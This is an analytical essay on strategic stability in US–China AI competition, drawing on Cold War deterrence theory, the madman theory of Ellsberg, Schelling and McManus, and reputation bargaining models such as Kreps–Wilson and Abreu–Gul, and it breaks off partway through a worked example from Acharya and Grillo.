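# Strategic stability in AI competition when key actors behave unpredictably

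## Strategic stability, the AI competition and what counts as unpredictable

Strategic stability is a condition in which no rival has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to enter an arms race in peacetime. American strategists developed the idea in the late 1950s for a world of two nuclear powers, and scholars now apply it to the competition between the United States and China over advanced artificial intelligence. The theory depends on each side being able to estimate fairly well what the other will do next. Some of the most important people in AI make this hard because they reverse their decisions, leave their intentions vague, decide in private or, at least as their rivals see it, act without thinking about the consequences.

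### Stability and its two parts

Governments and scholars have never settled on one meaning of "strategic stability." In 1990, Washington and Moscow agreed on a narrow one, calling a situation stable if no country had a reason to launch a nuclear first strike (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) also lists wider uses, some of which cover any peaceful relationship between states. The narrow meaning is more useful because an analyst who adopts it knows which incentives to look for.

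Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns incentives to strike first once a crisis has begun. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in 1960 that if whoever fires first can destroy much of the other side's arsenal, each side has a reason to fire, and each knows that the other does too. The fear of attack then becomes a motive for attacking. Nobody has yet used a nuclear weapon for this reason, but governments have moved closer to doing so. On October 18, 1969, during the border conflict between China and the Soviet Union, the Chinese defense minister Lin Biao feared an imminent Soviet nuclear attack and put China's nuclear forces on alert. Acton points out that an alert can protect weapons by dispersing them, but it can also alarm the opponent and raise the chance of an accidental launch.

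Arms-race stability concerns incentives to build more or faster in peacetime. Until 1962, the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev tolerated having a small force of long-range nuclear weapons. Early that year, he learned that American officials had studied a first-strike plan the previous summer, at the height of the Berlin crisis. According to Acton, the news helped persuade him to authorize a major build-up of long-range forces and to send shorter-range missiles to Cuba in the meantime.

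Acton treats the two parts of strategic stability as the same phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears a first strike can fire within minutes, go on alert within hours, redeploy existing weapons within months or build new ones over years. He also concedes that the mathematical models in the Cold War literature included what analysts could quantify, such as the hardness of silos and the accuracy of missiles, but left out "emotion, pressure, bad advice, miscalculation, misperception or poor communication". An unpredictable leader does damage through these omitted factors. Critics such as David Yost object that wars have political causes, which no balance of forces will remove. Acton accepts this but does not think it counts against strategic stability, because whatever brings two states to the brink of war, it is better if neither feels pushed to shoot first.

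The concept of strategic stability needs some adjustment for AI, because language models differ from missiles. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* defines it more broadly, as a condition in which countries perceive a stable balance of power and so see no need to start or escalate a war unless they deliberately choose one. This balance includes intentions as well as capabilities, so a rival whose intentions nobody can read disturbs it even without building anything.

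### Threats and promises

Deterrence means using a threat to persuade a rival not to start something. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, means using a threat to persuade a rival to do something or to stop something already begun. American threats to keep the Soviet Union from seizing West Berlin were deterrence. The Johnson administration tried compellence when it bombed North Vietnam to end Hanoi's support for the Viet Cong insurgency, but the bombing failed. In AI, the same threat against a data center can be deterrence before a rival begins a dangerous training run and compellence once the run has begun.

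Both depend on assurance, the often unspoken promise that the threatening side will not attack or punish a rival who complies. A government that expects sabotage whether or not it halts a project has little reason to halt it.

Threats and assurances work against each other, as Schelling's own work shows. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* compares his writing on arms control, which aimed to make the superpowers less afraid of each other, with a memo he sent to President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961. The memo recommended that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to raise the risk facing the Soviet leadership, and that hitting military targets should be incidental. Uncertainty strengthens that kind of threat but undermines reassurance, so a reputation for madness can both help and hurt the actor who has it.

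### Who decides, and what they can decide alone

Heads of state hold the widest powers. A US president can order a covert operation or a military strike, and can issue an executive order on AI or revoke a predecessor's, but needs Congress to pass a statute and the Senate to approve a treaty. Xi Jinping heads China's Communist Party and commands its armed forces. No legislature could refuse him, and outsiders see little of how he makes decisions. Leaders can also make smaller commitments on their own authority. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans would keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The agreement is not a treaty, so a later president could abandon it without anyone's approval.

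Senior officials have less authority than leaders but often decide faster. They draft export rules and choose when to issue them, decide what to tell the other side's diplomats, and advise on how to interpret intelligence about a rival's AI program. A leader can overrule them at any moment, so their assurances are reliable only while the leader supports them.

The heads of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, choose when to begin a training run, how long to test the result and whether to publish it. No Cold War executive had this kind of control. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the American lab Anthropic, revealed that the company had delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks. In October, the Chinese company Moonshot deliberately reduced its new model's ability to write working cyberattacks before releasing it, according to *Kimi K3.1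 Pro* (Maier, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on such choices. But lab heads cannot bind their competitors, and their governments can cut off their access to chips or customers.

### The competition at the end of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead on the American side, with Meta and Amazon behind them. The best-known Chinese developers include Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Chinese labs are strongest in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, while the leading American models are closed and available only through their makers' services. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a public closed model first reached the score of the best open one. For Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November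 4, 2026, and 93 days on December 3. It grows daily until a better open model appears. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Neither figure covers models that labs have not released. Amodei, who can at least see his own company's unreleased models, writes that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models and rarely more than a few months apart from one another (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

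Progress is very fast by most measures. METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks the "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also estimates that Anthropic is advancing at about twice its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives that estimate as the main reason for forecasting that AI will be able to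 replace a company's human researchers in 2027. Naam (2026) disputes this picture in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that, at 80 percent success, extrapolations from METR's trend give task lengths 33 times those in OpenAI's data on its own work and 41 times those in Google's, and that OpenAI's internal figure has been growing more slowly than the extrapolations predict.

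This disagreement itself matters for stability, because an official in Beijing who believes METR's curve will judge the race differently from one who believes Naam's and will want a different response.

### Why the next move matters more

If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a 93-day lead is worth about 85 percent of a doubling, so the leader's model would handle tasks some 1.8 times as long as the follower's. This estimate mixes two measures and gives only an order of magnitude. The advantage is real, but a single decision can largely undo it. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of the lead, and a government that needs two months to learn of a rival's move, argue about it and respond would use up almost two-thirds. In Acton's scheme, building new weapons takes years, which leaves time for diplomacy between steps, whereas a lab can start or postpone a training run in weeks.

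The move may also be hard to detect. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected the fallout on paper filters, yet some American officials refused to believe the evidence. An essay published by the Modern War Institute at West Point predicts that the arrival of superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in every cognitive field, will produce no comparable sign.

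Analysts draw opposite lessons from this. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps thinks the danger lies in the long period before AI matches humans across most tasks, when rivals misjudge each other's progress. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might shorten this period. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks speed is the problem because developers in a fast race gain by skimping on safety. Kreps's remedy depends on transparency as much as speed, and it is hard to see why rivals in a close race would be transparent.

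The lead may also be worth less than the racers think. James Fearon argues in that volume that advanced AI will not protect any state from nuclear retaliation, so even a large lead would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed rival. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom the Modern War Institute essay cites, has found that general-purpose technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread through an economy, and that a state's ability to absorb them often mattered more than inventing them. If Fearon and Ding are right, a three-month lead hardly matters. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, warns that fear of a rival's breakthrough could prompt a preventive attack even if the fear is unfounded.

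### Four kinds of unpredictability

A rival usually needs to know only the range of actions a leader is likely to take, not the exact one. *Stability by Any Other Name (2025)* quotes the scholar Ven Bruusgaard, who makes a similar point that nuclear doctrine limits which choices are possible for a leader in a crisis, though it can't be used to predict which one the leader will make. People call an actor unpredictable for at least four reasons, and only some of them remove the limits on what the actor might do.

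Volatility means frequent reversals of policy. In April 2025 Washington in effect stopped the chipmaker Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, and in July it agreed to let sales resume. That October Beijing announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, including case-by-case review of exports for advanced chips, and it suspended them the following month. Both governments stated their policies openly each time, so a rival knew the current policy but could not count on it still applying the next quarter.

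Deliberate ambiguity leaves open a known range of responses, so an adversary can still list the possibilities and prepare for the worst of them. Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a semi-automated Soviet system for passing launch authority downward if an attack disables the leadership, and it has been less clear than Washington or Beijing about keeping humans in control. American policy is also vague in places. General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that the military would bring AI into nuclear command in a "tailored" fashion, but he did not specify where. That vagueness may not have been deliberate, since perhaps nobody had decided yet.

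Secrecy hides decisions from outsiders even when the person making them is steady. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusual access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek shocked Washington with its cheap and capable models. Neither company behaved erratically. Better inspection or intelligence would help with secrecy but not with a leader who changes his mind.

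Irrationality is a failure to weigh consequences, whether from impulse, anger or delusion. It is the hardest of the four to establish from outside, because frightening conduct is often calculated. North Korea declared in 2022 that an attack on its nuclear command system would trigger a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", and some American analysts want an AI-enabled "dead hand" for the United States. Both are meant to convince an enemy that killing the leadership would not prevent retaliation, which is ordinary deterrence even if it could look mad. A better example of irrationality is automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output because a machine produced it. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system, which did not use AI, reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be a malfunction. An American or Russian officer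 who had learned to defer to an AI system might pass the same warning up the chain of command without questioning it.

Rivals can easily mistake one kind of unpredictability for another. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called in September for slower gains in capability, and the delay he disclosed in November was consistent with that. A suspicious reader in Beijing, unable to inspect Anthropic's computers, might still think the delay was a ruse. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) argues that the American lead is too short for a domestic slowdown to make the risks very small, and that an international agreement is probably necessary. Such an agreement would require each side to judge whether the other's restraint was real and would last.

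Three questions follow. Does an unpredictable rival lead others to race harder, or give them reason to hold back? Can a state deter a dangerous AI project when it cannot tell how the other side will interpret the threat, or when its own threats look erratic? What kind of agreement could survive if a government or lab leader may abandon it without warning?

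## How perceived madness can strengthen a threat and weaken a promise

A country that carried out a threat of nuclear war would ruin itself, so a rival may assume that no sane leader would do it. According to the madman theory, leaders who seem mad to their rivals can coerce them more easily, because the rivals will then believe threats that they would not believe from a sane person. Richard Nixon gave the theory its name, but Machiavelli wrote in 1517 that it can sometimes be wise to fake madness. The American strategists Daniel Ellsberg and Thomas Schelling developed the modern version, but neither recommended it to their own government.

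### Ellsberg's blackmailer

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a public lecture from March 1959, models coercion as a simple game. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can punish or accept. Punishing the victim usually hurts the threatener too, which makes the threat hard to believe. Ellsberg listed four ways the threatener can make it more believable. He can bind himself irrevocably, put up something he will forfeit if he backs down, make the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or appear irrational, which Ellsberg said Hitler did by actually being irrational.

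Another lecture in the series, "The Political Uses of Madness", developed that last technique. *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, by the political scientist Roseanne McManus (2019), builds on the lecture and describes two ways madness can make a threat credible.

One way to strengthen a threat is to appear unpredictable, so that the victim believes "this blackmailer is at least 1% likely to do anything." A government that expects war to destroy most of its cities may give up something minor to avoid even a 1 percent chance of it. Ellsberg thought this approach worked best against a victim who would tolerate only a very small risk of war.

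The other route is what Ellsberg called deviation from "normal" payoffs. The blackmailer is consistent, rational and even predictable, but he wants things that his opponent did not expect anyone to want. He may not care how much he loses in a war, or he may regard anything short of total victory as worthless. A victim who understands this faces almost certain war if he refuses, rather than the mere chance of war he would face with an unpredictable blackmailer. Ellsberg thought Hitler had used both routes, relying on unpredictability when he sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936 and on abnormal payoffs when he demanded the Sudetenland, the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, in 1938.

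### Schelling's paradox

Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that being visibly rational can be a handicap. In his example, a man who knocks on a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Schelling also warned against treating irrationality as a single quantity that people have more or less of. It can mean inconsistent values, faulty calculation or an inability to take in messages, and sometimes it only means that the decision came from a group whose members wanted different things.

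Some of these defects protect a person from other people's threats without strengthening his own. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, gives the example of Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister in the early 1950s. British and American diplomats tried to explain what would happen to Iran if he stayed obstinate in the dispute over the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, and apparently could not tell whether he understood them. A threat cannot work on someone who does not understand it, so the other side may never make it. This protection is limited because the other side can still act without the person's cooperation, as the American and British intelligence services did when they helped to overthrow Mossadegh in 1953.

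The same chapter uses the example of a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who supplies anarchists with explosives. He carries a bomb, and the London police leave him alone because they believe he would set it off. Whether he actually would matters only if someone tries to arrest him.

Schelling did not want the United States to imitate the chemist, because a government that has to look responsible in the rest of its foreign policy can hardly appear impulsive on the most important questions. Americans, he wrote, would have to "substitute brains and skill for obstinacy or insanity." He meant that they should put themselves in a position where they would have to respond as they had said they would, or would suffer overwhelming consequences if they didn't. An army that has burned the bridge behind it will fight if the enemy keeps coming, however calm its general is. Chiang Kai-shek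 did much the same when he moved a large part of his best troops to Quemoy, an island just off the Chinese mainland. They could hardly have evacuated under fire, so Beijing could predict that they would resist.

Ellsberg was more hostile to the idea. McManus reports that he denied in his memoirs ever thinking the strategy advisable for an American leader, and that he told her by email he had meant it as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave. He made both statements decades after the lectures, but *Berlin Revisited*, a letter he wrote to the *Harvard Crimson* at the time, gives them some support. In it he insisted that all six lectures were abstract analysis of threats in bargaining and that he had drawn no policy lesson for the Berlin crisis from the example of Munich. The letter doesn't mention a warning, but it makes it unlikely that he was offering advice. The historian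 Jeffrey Kimball, in History News Network's *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?*, concludes that none of the strategists in this circle advocated a madman strategy in the late 1950s. He says that Henry Kissinger, who belonged to the circle, came to support the strategy only when he was working for Nixon.

### The promise inside the threat

So far the argument concerns only whether the victim believes the threat. Coercion also requires assurance that complying will prevent the harm. Schelling argues in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the 1966 book, that the victim's pain has to depend on the victim's behavior. Someone told "One more step and I shoot" has no reason to stop if they expect to be shot anyway.

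A short calculation with invented numbers can illustrate how the threat and the assurance combine. Suppose the target would lose W in a war and C by conceding the demand. Let p1 be the chance that the threatening leader attacks if the target defies him, and p0 the chance that he attacks even if the target complies.

If the target defies the leader, its expected loss is p1 × W. If it complies, it gives up C and still runs the remaining risk of war, so its expected loss is C + p0 × W. Complying is the better choice when it loses less than defying, which is the case when

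(p1 − p0) × W > C

What counts is therefore the gap between the two probabilities, and the size of p1 alone settles nothing.

Suppose the target loses 100 if it is attacked (W) and 5 if it complies (C). A leader who is dangerous only when provoked attacks 10 percent of the time after defiance and 1 percent of the time after compliance. Complying reduces the target's expected loss from an attack by 9, which is more than the 5 it gives up, so it complies. A leader who is dangerous at all times attacks 20 percent of the time after defiance and 17 percent of the time after compliance. Complying with him reduces the expected loss from an attack by only 3, so the target refuses, even though he is twice as likely as the first leader to attack after defiance.

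The target would give in if he convinced it that defiance carried a risk above 22 percent, or that compliance carried a risk below 15 percent. Raising the perceived risk of defiance by one point helps him as much as lowering the perceived risk of compliance by one point. But an outburst that makes him look more dangerous to those who defy him will probably make him look more dangerous to everyone, including those who comply. If both perceived risks rise by the same amount, he gains no leverage.

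Ellsberg's unpredictable blackmailer also has trouble promising safety in return for compliance. If compliance brought complete safety, a 1 percent chance of war after refusal would be enough to extract any concession less than a hundredth as bad for the victim as war. But taken literally, a man who is at least 1 percent likely to do *anything* is at least 1 percent likely to attack a victim who has just complied. The threat works only if the victim thinks the blackmailer is less likely to attack after compliance than after refusal.

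The calculation favors the threatening leader by assuming that war would be equally bad for the target whether or not it has conceded. But concessions often involve territory or weapons, and a state that has given these up will do worse in a later war. McManus cites a formal model she built with Andrew Kydd, in which a state that loses little by fighting can have more trouble getting its way peacefully, because its target fears a later attack and hesitates to weaken itself.

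### McManus's four kinds of perceived madness

Madness can widen the gap or close it, depending on the kind of madness that rivals perceive. McManus classifies leaders by how their opponents expect them to behave, not by psychiatric diagnosis. Opponents who expect an impulsive attack will respond in much the same way whatever disorder they blame for it, and whether or not the leader is really mad.

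Her typology has two dimensions. The first separates extreme preferences from non-consequential decision-making. A leader with extreme preferences calculates rationally but is less troubled than most by the losses of war, places unusually high value on what is at stake, or enjoys risk. Rivals who know his preferences can predict what he will do. A leader given to non-consequential decision-making sometimes acts without weighing the consequences, and even an occasional lapse affects how others treat him.

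The second dimension is whether the madness is situational, appearing only over certain issues or after certain provocations, or dispositional, showing in everything the leader does. For each combination, McManus makes a prediction about coercion and gives one leader as an example.

| | Extreme preferences | Non-consequential decision-making |
|---|---|---|
| **Situational** | Helpful (Adolf Hitler over the Sudetenland) | Potentially helpful (Nikita Khrushchev over Berlin) |
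| **Dispositional** | Harmful (Saddam Hussein against the George W. Bush administration) | Harmful (Muammar al-Qaddafi against the Reagan administration) |

Situational extreme preferences help most because they make a leader's threat believable without weakening his promise. If he would go to any lengths for one region but has ordinary aims elsewhere, his rivals can be almost certain that he will fight for that region. They can also hand it over without expecting another demand. McManus finds this pattern in British thinking during the Sudetenland crisis. In early September 1938 the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, complained that the fate of hundreds of millions of people depended on one man who was "half mad". McManus argues that concession was tolerable because the British believed, or at least hoped, that Hitler's extreme aims went no further than uniting ethnic Germans. That belief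 helped Hitler, but it was wrong. He took Prague six months after getting the Sudetenland, and within a year Britain was at war with him.

A leader whose lapses are situational behaves rationally most of the time but may lash out when someone defies him. Rivals have a reason to comply, since complying still keeps them safe, but they cannot be sure how he will respond to defiance, and some will take the chance. Suppose again that a target would lose 100 in a war, and that it would lose 30 by conceding. It would give in to a leader who was certain to attack, but it would defy one who had only a 20 percent chance of losing his temper, because its expected loss from defiance would be only 20. McManus therefore rates this reputation below one for situational extreme preferences.

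Dispositional extreme preferences make a threat just as believable but undermine the promise that should go with it. A leader who thinks war never does him much harm, or who always wants more than he has, has a commitment problem because he cannot believably promise how he will behave later. His rivals expect more demands. If they foresee twenty, and each concession means a loss of 5 units, they would lose 100 in total, as much as in the war they hoped to prevent. The leader may also be stronger by the time war comes. McManus concludes that rivals who think war is inevitable may prefer to fight early. They may still comply for a while to gain time, so such a leader can win some concessions.

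Under dispositional non-consequential decision-making, what happens to the target depends little on what it does. Rivals think such a leader, like the one in the example with probabilities of 20 and 17 percent, might attack unprovoked on a change of mood, so obeying him makes them only slightly safer. Because they also expect more outbursts, they have a motive to remove or weaken him while they can.

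The most predictable kind of madness is therefore the most useful in bargaining. To benefit, a leader has to seem immovable about one thing and reasonable about everything else, which is not what people usually mean by "erratic".

The evidence for the typology is weaker than the reasoning behind it. McManus had few well-documented leaders to choose from, and she presents the four cases as a check on whether her argument is plausible, noting that other factors also shaped the outcomes. Her separate statistical study found that a reputation for madness rarely helps in a crisis. The predictions also assume that the opponent knows which kind of leader he faces, but Chamberlain had to guess and was wrong. A leader who stages a fit of rage over one issue cannot control whether his rivals conclude that he is touchy about that issue or unstable in general, and the typology predicts that the first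 reputation would help him while the second would hurt him. McManus leaves open how leaders acquire these reputations and whether they can do so deliberately.

### Danger without a madman

A threat of mutual disaster can also be believable when everyone involved is sane. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", and writers often confuse it with the madman theory.

Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that, as a rule, one must threaten that one *will* act, not that one *may*. Someone who says he may retaliate admits that he still has a choice, and his opponent can guess that he will prefer not to when the time comes. Kissinger raised a similar worry in 1957, warning in a passage Kimball quotes that deliberate vagueness about when America would fight could suggest that it did not intend to resist at all.

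A threat that war "may" follow becomes believable when the threatener does not fully control the outcome. In a crisis, both sides put forces on alert, officers have less time to check warnings, and each government may misread the other, so the chance of a war that nobody chose goes up. An aggressor who understands this has a reason to hold back even if he is sure the other side's leader would never deliberately start a nuclear war. Schelling pictured the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery toward the bottom. Two people roped together on it are both in danger if one walks further down, even if neither means to jump.

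Thomas Schelling used a rowing boat to show how some threats become credible. If one passenger says he will tip the boat over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, the danger is real at once, and the other can end it by rowing.

The size of the risk matters, especially in compellence. Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins every day and sets off total war if a certain number comes up. Its owner cannot switch it off until the rival complies. Because the danger starts immediately, too large a threat defeats its purpose. A risk of 1 percent a week adds up to about 10 percent over ten weeks, which leaves the rival time to give way. At 10 percent a week, the chance of war within a month would be about one in three, and few governments would dare to start the box.

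Schelling's advice on uncertainty is nearly the opposite of Ellsberg's first route. He wrote that it may make sense to keep an enemy guessing about how events will turn out, but not about one's own motivation. The writer Jonathan Schell, whom Kimball also quotes, distinguished a foe who fears you might slip over the edge from one who fears you are lunatic enough to go over on purpose.

The difference matters most for the promise. If the danger comes from a crisis, the target can reduce it by withdrawing, even without trusting the other leader's character, because forces stand down and there are fewer chances for a mistake. In the earlier calculation, compliance lowers p0 by changing the situation. This assurance is imperfect, since the box might go off before the rival has time to comply. But a target that fears a leader's permanent disposition cannot get even this assurance by retreating.

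The two kinds of danger overlap. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) counts problems of self-control as well as accidents among the sources of risk. Schelling also listed displays of "irresponsibility" among the actions that make a limited war seem more likely to get out of hand. A normally sensible leader who loses his temper in a crisis is part of what Schelling meant by chance, and he also fits McManus's description of situational non-consequential decision-making.

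In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling argued that no government can guarantee its own restraint in every circumstance. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba with "a full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union. Schelling observed that this contradicted Kennedy's own policy of proportionate response. He added that even if Kennedy had promised moderation, a single missile could still have set off an all-out war.

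This also makes it hard to learn from crises that ended well. If a confrontation had a one in twenty chance of leading to war, peace was the likely result, so a peaceful ending does not prove that the danger was imaginary or that the leader who created it was in control. Schelling compared the mistake to surviving one round of Russian roulette and deciding that the game is safe.

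## Bargaining models in which one side may be irrational

When a rival leader refuses to back down, a government learns something about him. How much it learns depends on what it already believed and on what a rational leader would have done in his place. Game theorists model this by supposing that the rival is probably an ordinary strategist but has a small chance of being a committed type, a player who follows a fixed tough course whatever the consequences. The government cannot observe which type it faces, so it uses Bayes' rule to revise the odds as the rival acts, shifting them toward the type more likely to have acted that way.

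Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a leader is committed, and that a sane leader would back down in half of all confrontations. One refusal raises its estimate to 9.5 percent, and five in a row raise it to 63 percent. Because refusing makes a leader look committed, a sane leader has a reason to refuse too. But if every sane leader refuses, a refusal carries no information and the estimate stays at 5 percent. Solving a model therefore requires working out how often a sane player will imitate the committed type when the opponent knows he has a motive to do so.

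### The chain store

The first answers came from the economics of competition. Reinhard Selten had described a chain store with branches in, say, 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war that hurts both. In the last town a sane chain will share, because there are no competitors left to deter. The competitor in the 19th town can work this out, so a price war there would deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. A sane chain therefore never fights and every competitor enters, although most people would expect the chain to fight the first one to deter the rest.

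Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a small doubt about the chain's payoffs, which completely changed the result. In an example with invented numbers, a competitor gains 1 if the chain shares the market and loses 1 in a price war, so it enters only if it thinks a price war is less likely than not. The chain gains more from an uncontested town than it loses in a price war. There is a 1 percent chance that the chain is a committed type that always fights.

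In the last town, only a committed chain would fight, so the competitor stays out only if it thinks the chance of commitment is above 50 percent. In the town before that, a sane chain may also fight to protect its reputation, so a 25 percent chance of commitment is enough to keep the competitor out. The required chance halves with each earlier town and is below 1 percent when seven towns remain. The first 14 competitors therefore stay out.

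The pretence starts to fail when six towns are left. The next competitor enters, and the chain fights with a probability of only 32 percent. If it fights, its reputation rises to about 3 percent and the next competitor hesitates. If it shares the market, everyone knows that it is sane, and all the remaining competitors enter. Even in a chain of 100 towns, only the last six would be contested.

Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar result the same year in *Predation and Reputation* (1982). They were answering economists who thought predatory pricing made no sense because it costs the predator money and is unlikely to drive the rival out. A price war that loses money in one market can still be profitable overall if it keeps competitors out of others.

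This implies that a political leader gains most from appearing obstinate when he has many disputes ahead of him. His rivals should be more skeptical of his obstinacy late in his time in office, when he has less reason to protect his reputation.

### When both sides may be committed

In these models only the chain has a reputation, but two governments can each doubt the other's sanity. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models that situation. Players 1 and 2 divide a prize worth 1 and demand shares a1 and a2, which add up to more than 1. Each player may be sane or a committed type who will never accept less than his demand. Each can hold out or concede at any moment, and a player who concedes gets what the other's demand leaves.

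A rational player gains nothing by proposing a compromise, because the offer would reveal that he is rational. An opponent who might still be irrational could then wait for him to give in completely. The contest becomes a war of attrition, in which each side hopes to outlast the other.

While it lasts, a player i concedes at a constant rate

λ_i = r_j (1 − a_i) / (a_i + a_j − 1)

where r_j is the other player's discount rate, a measure of impatience. It may seem odd that one player's rate should depend on the other's impatience. The reason is that i has to concede just fast enough to keep j indifferent between waiting and giving in. If i conceded any faster, j would never give in, and if i conceded any more slowly, j would do so immediately.

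Suppose that both players demand 0.6 and have discount rates of 0.1 a year. A player who concedes gets 0.4, so he loses about 0.04 by delaying his concession for a year. If his opponent concedes first, he gets 0.6, which is 0.2 more. The expected gain from waiting offsets the loss if the opponent concedes at a rate of 0.04/0.2 = 0.2 a year. This rate is the same for both players.

A player's reputation for being committed grows as he holds out, because rational players gradually concede and committed ones never do. At a concession rate of 0.2 per year, the probability that a player still holding out is committed grows by about 22 percent a year. It reaches 100 percent after 11.5 years if it starts at 10 percent, and after 23 years if it starts at 1 percent.

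Abreu and Gul prove that both players' reputations for irrationality must reach certainty at the same moment. If player 1's reached it first, a rational player 2 would see no point in waiting and would concede immediately. Player 1 would foresee this and stop conceding shortly beforehand, which contradicts the constant rate of concession. So the player whose reputation builds more slowly must concede at the start with some probability to make up the difference.

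If the prior probability of being irrational is 10 percent for player 1 and 1 percent for player 2, player 2 concedes immediately with probability 0.9. In the remaining 10 percent of cases, his refusal raises the probability that he is irrational from 1 percent to 10 percent, level with player 1's. A rational player 1 can expect 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, and a rational player 2 can expect 0.4, the same as he would get by conceding immediately. Delay destroys only about 2 percent of the prize, because most of these disputes end immediately.

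If each player has a 10 percent prior probability of being committed, neither has to catch up in reputation, so neither concedes at once. Each rational player expects 0.4 of the prize, so between them they lose a fifth of it to delay. Half of these disputes last longer than 21 months. In 1 percent of them, both players are committed and never agree. Levin (2006) points out this possibility in lecture notes also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*.

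A reputation for obstinacy therefore helps a player if the other side does not have one. If both players start with a 1 percent prior probability of being obstinate, a player who could raise his own to 10 percent would raise his expected share from 0.4 to 0.58. If his opponent then did the same, both would be back at 0.4. The ratio between the priors determines who gives way at the start, so two leaders waste more of the prize when they seem equally mad than when one seems madder than the other.

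Greed and impatience both weaken a player. Suppose the priors stay at 10 percent each and player 1 demands 0.7 instead of 0.6. Player 2 now has less to lose by waiting, since conceding would bring him only 0.3, so player 1's reputation builds more slowly. Player 1 must concede at once with a probability of 44 percent, and his expected payoff is still only 0.4. If he keeps his demand at 0.6 but becomes twice as impatient, the probability that he must concede at once is 68 percent. A government that expects its technological lead to shrink, or a president who wants a deal before an election, would be impatient in this sense.

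The example with equal priors is a special case, because the players' demands and discount rates are also identical. Levin explains that if the players have the same prior but concede at different rates, the weaker one becomes almost certain to concede at once as that prior approaches zero. Abreu and Gul conclude that delay disappears when irrationality becomes negligible. If the players can also choose among many possible demands, they get shares inversely proportional to their impatience, so a player twice as impatient as his opponent gets a third of the prize.

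Laboratory subjects behave roughly as the theory predicts. In *Bargaining and Reputation: Experimental Evidence*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2008) added obstinate bargainers to the game and found that subjects imitated them. But the agreement is only qualitative. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026) note in *Reputational Spillovers* that the 2015 published version of these experiments found more aggressive demands and longer conflicts than the model predicts.

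### How a 1 percent doubt can start a war

In Abreu and Gul's model, holding out hurts the players only by delaying agreement. Acharya and Grillo (2015), in *War with Crazy Types*, study crises in which holding out can lead to war. In their simplest example, Country A chooses between peace and attacking Country B. If A attacks, B can surrender or retaliate. If B retaliates, A chooses between an armistice and total war. B thinks there is a small chance that A is a crazy type that always attacks and always chooses total war. A is certain that B is sane.

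In this example, the payoffs could be 2 for A and 3 for B under peace, 3 and 1 if B surrenders, 1.9 and 1.1 under an armistice, and 0 for both in total war. If B knew that A was sane, A would not attack, because B would retaliate to get 1.1 from an armistice rather than 1 from surrender, and A would end up with 1.9 instead of the 2 it gets from peace.

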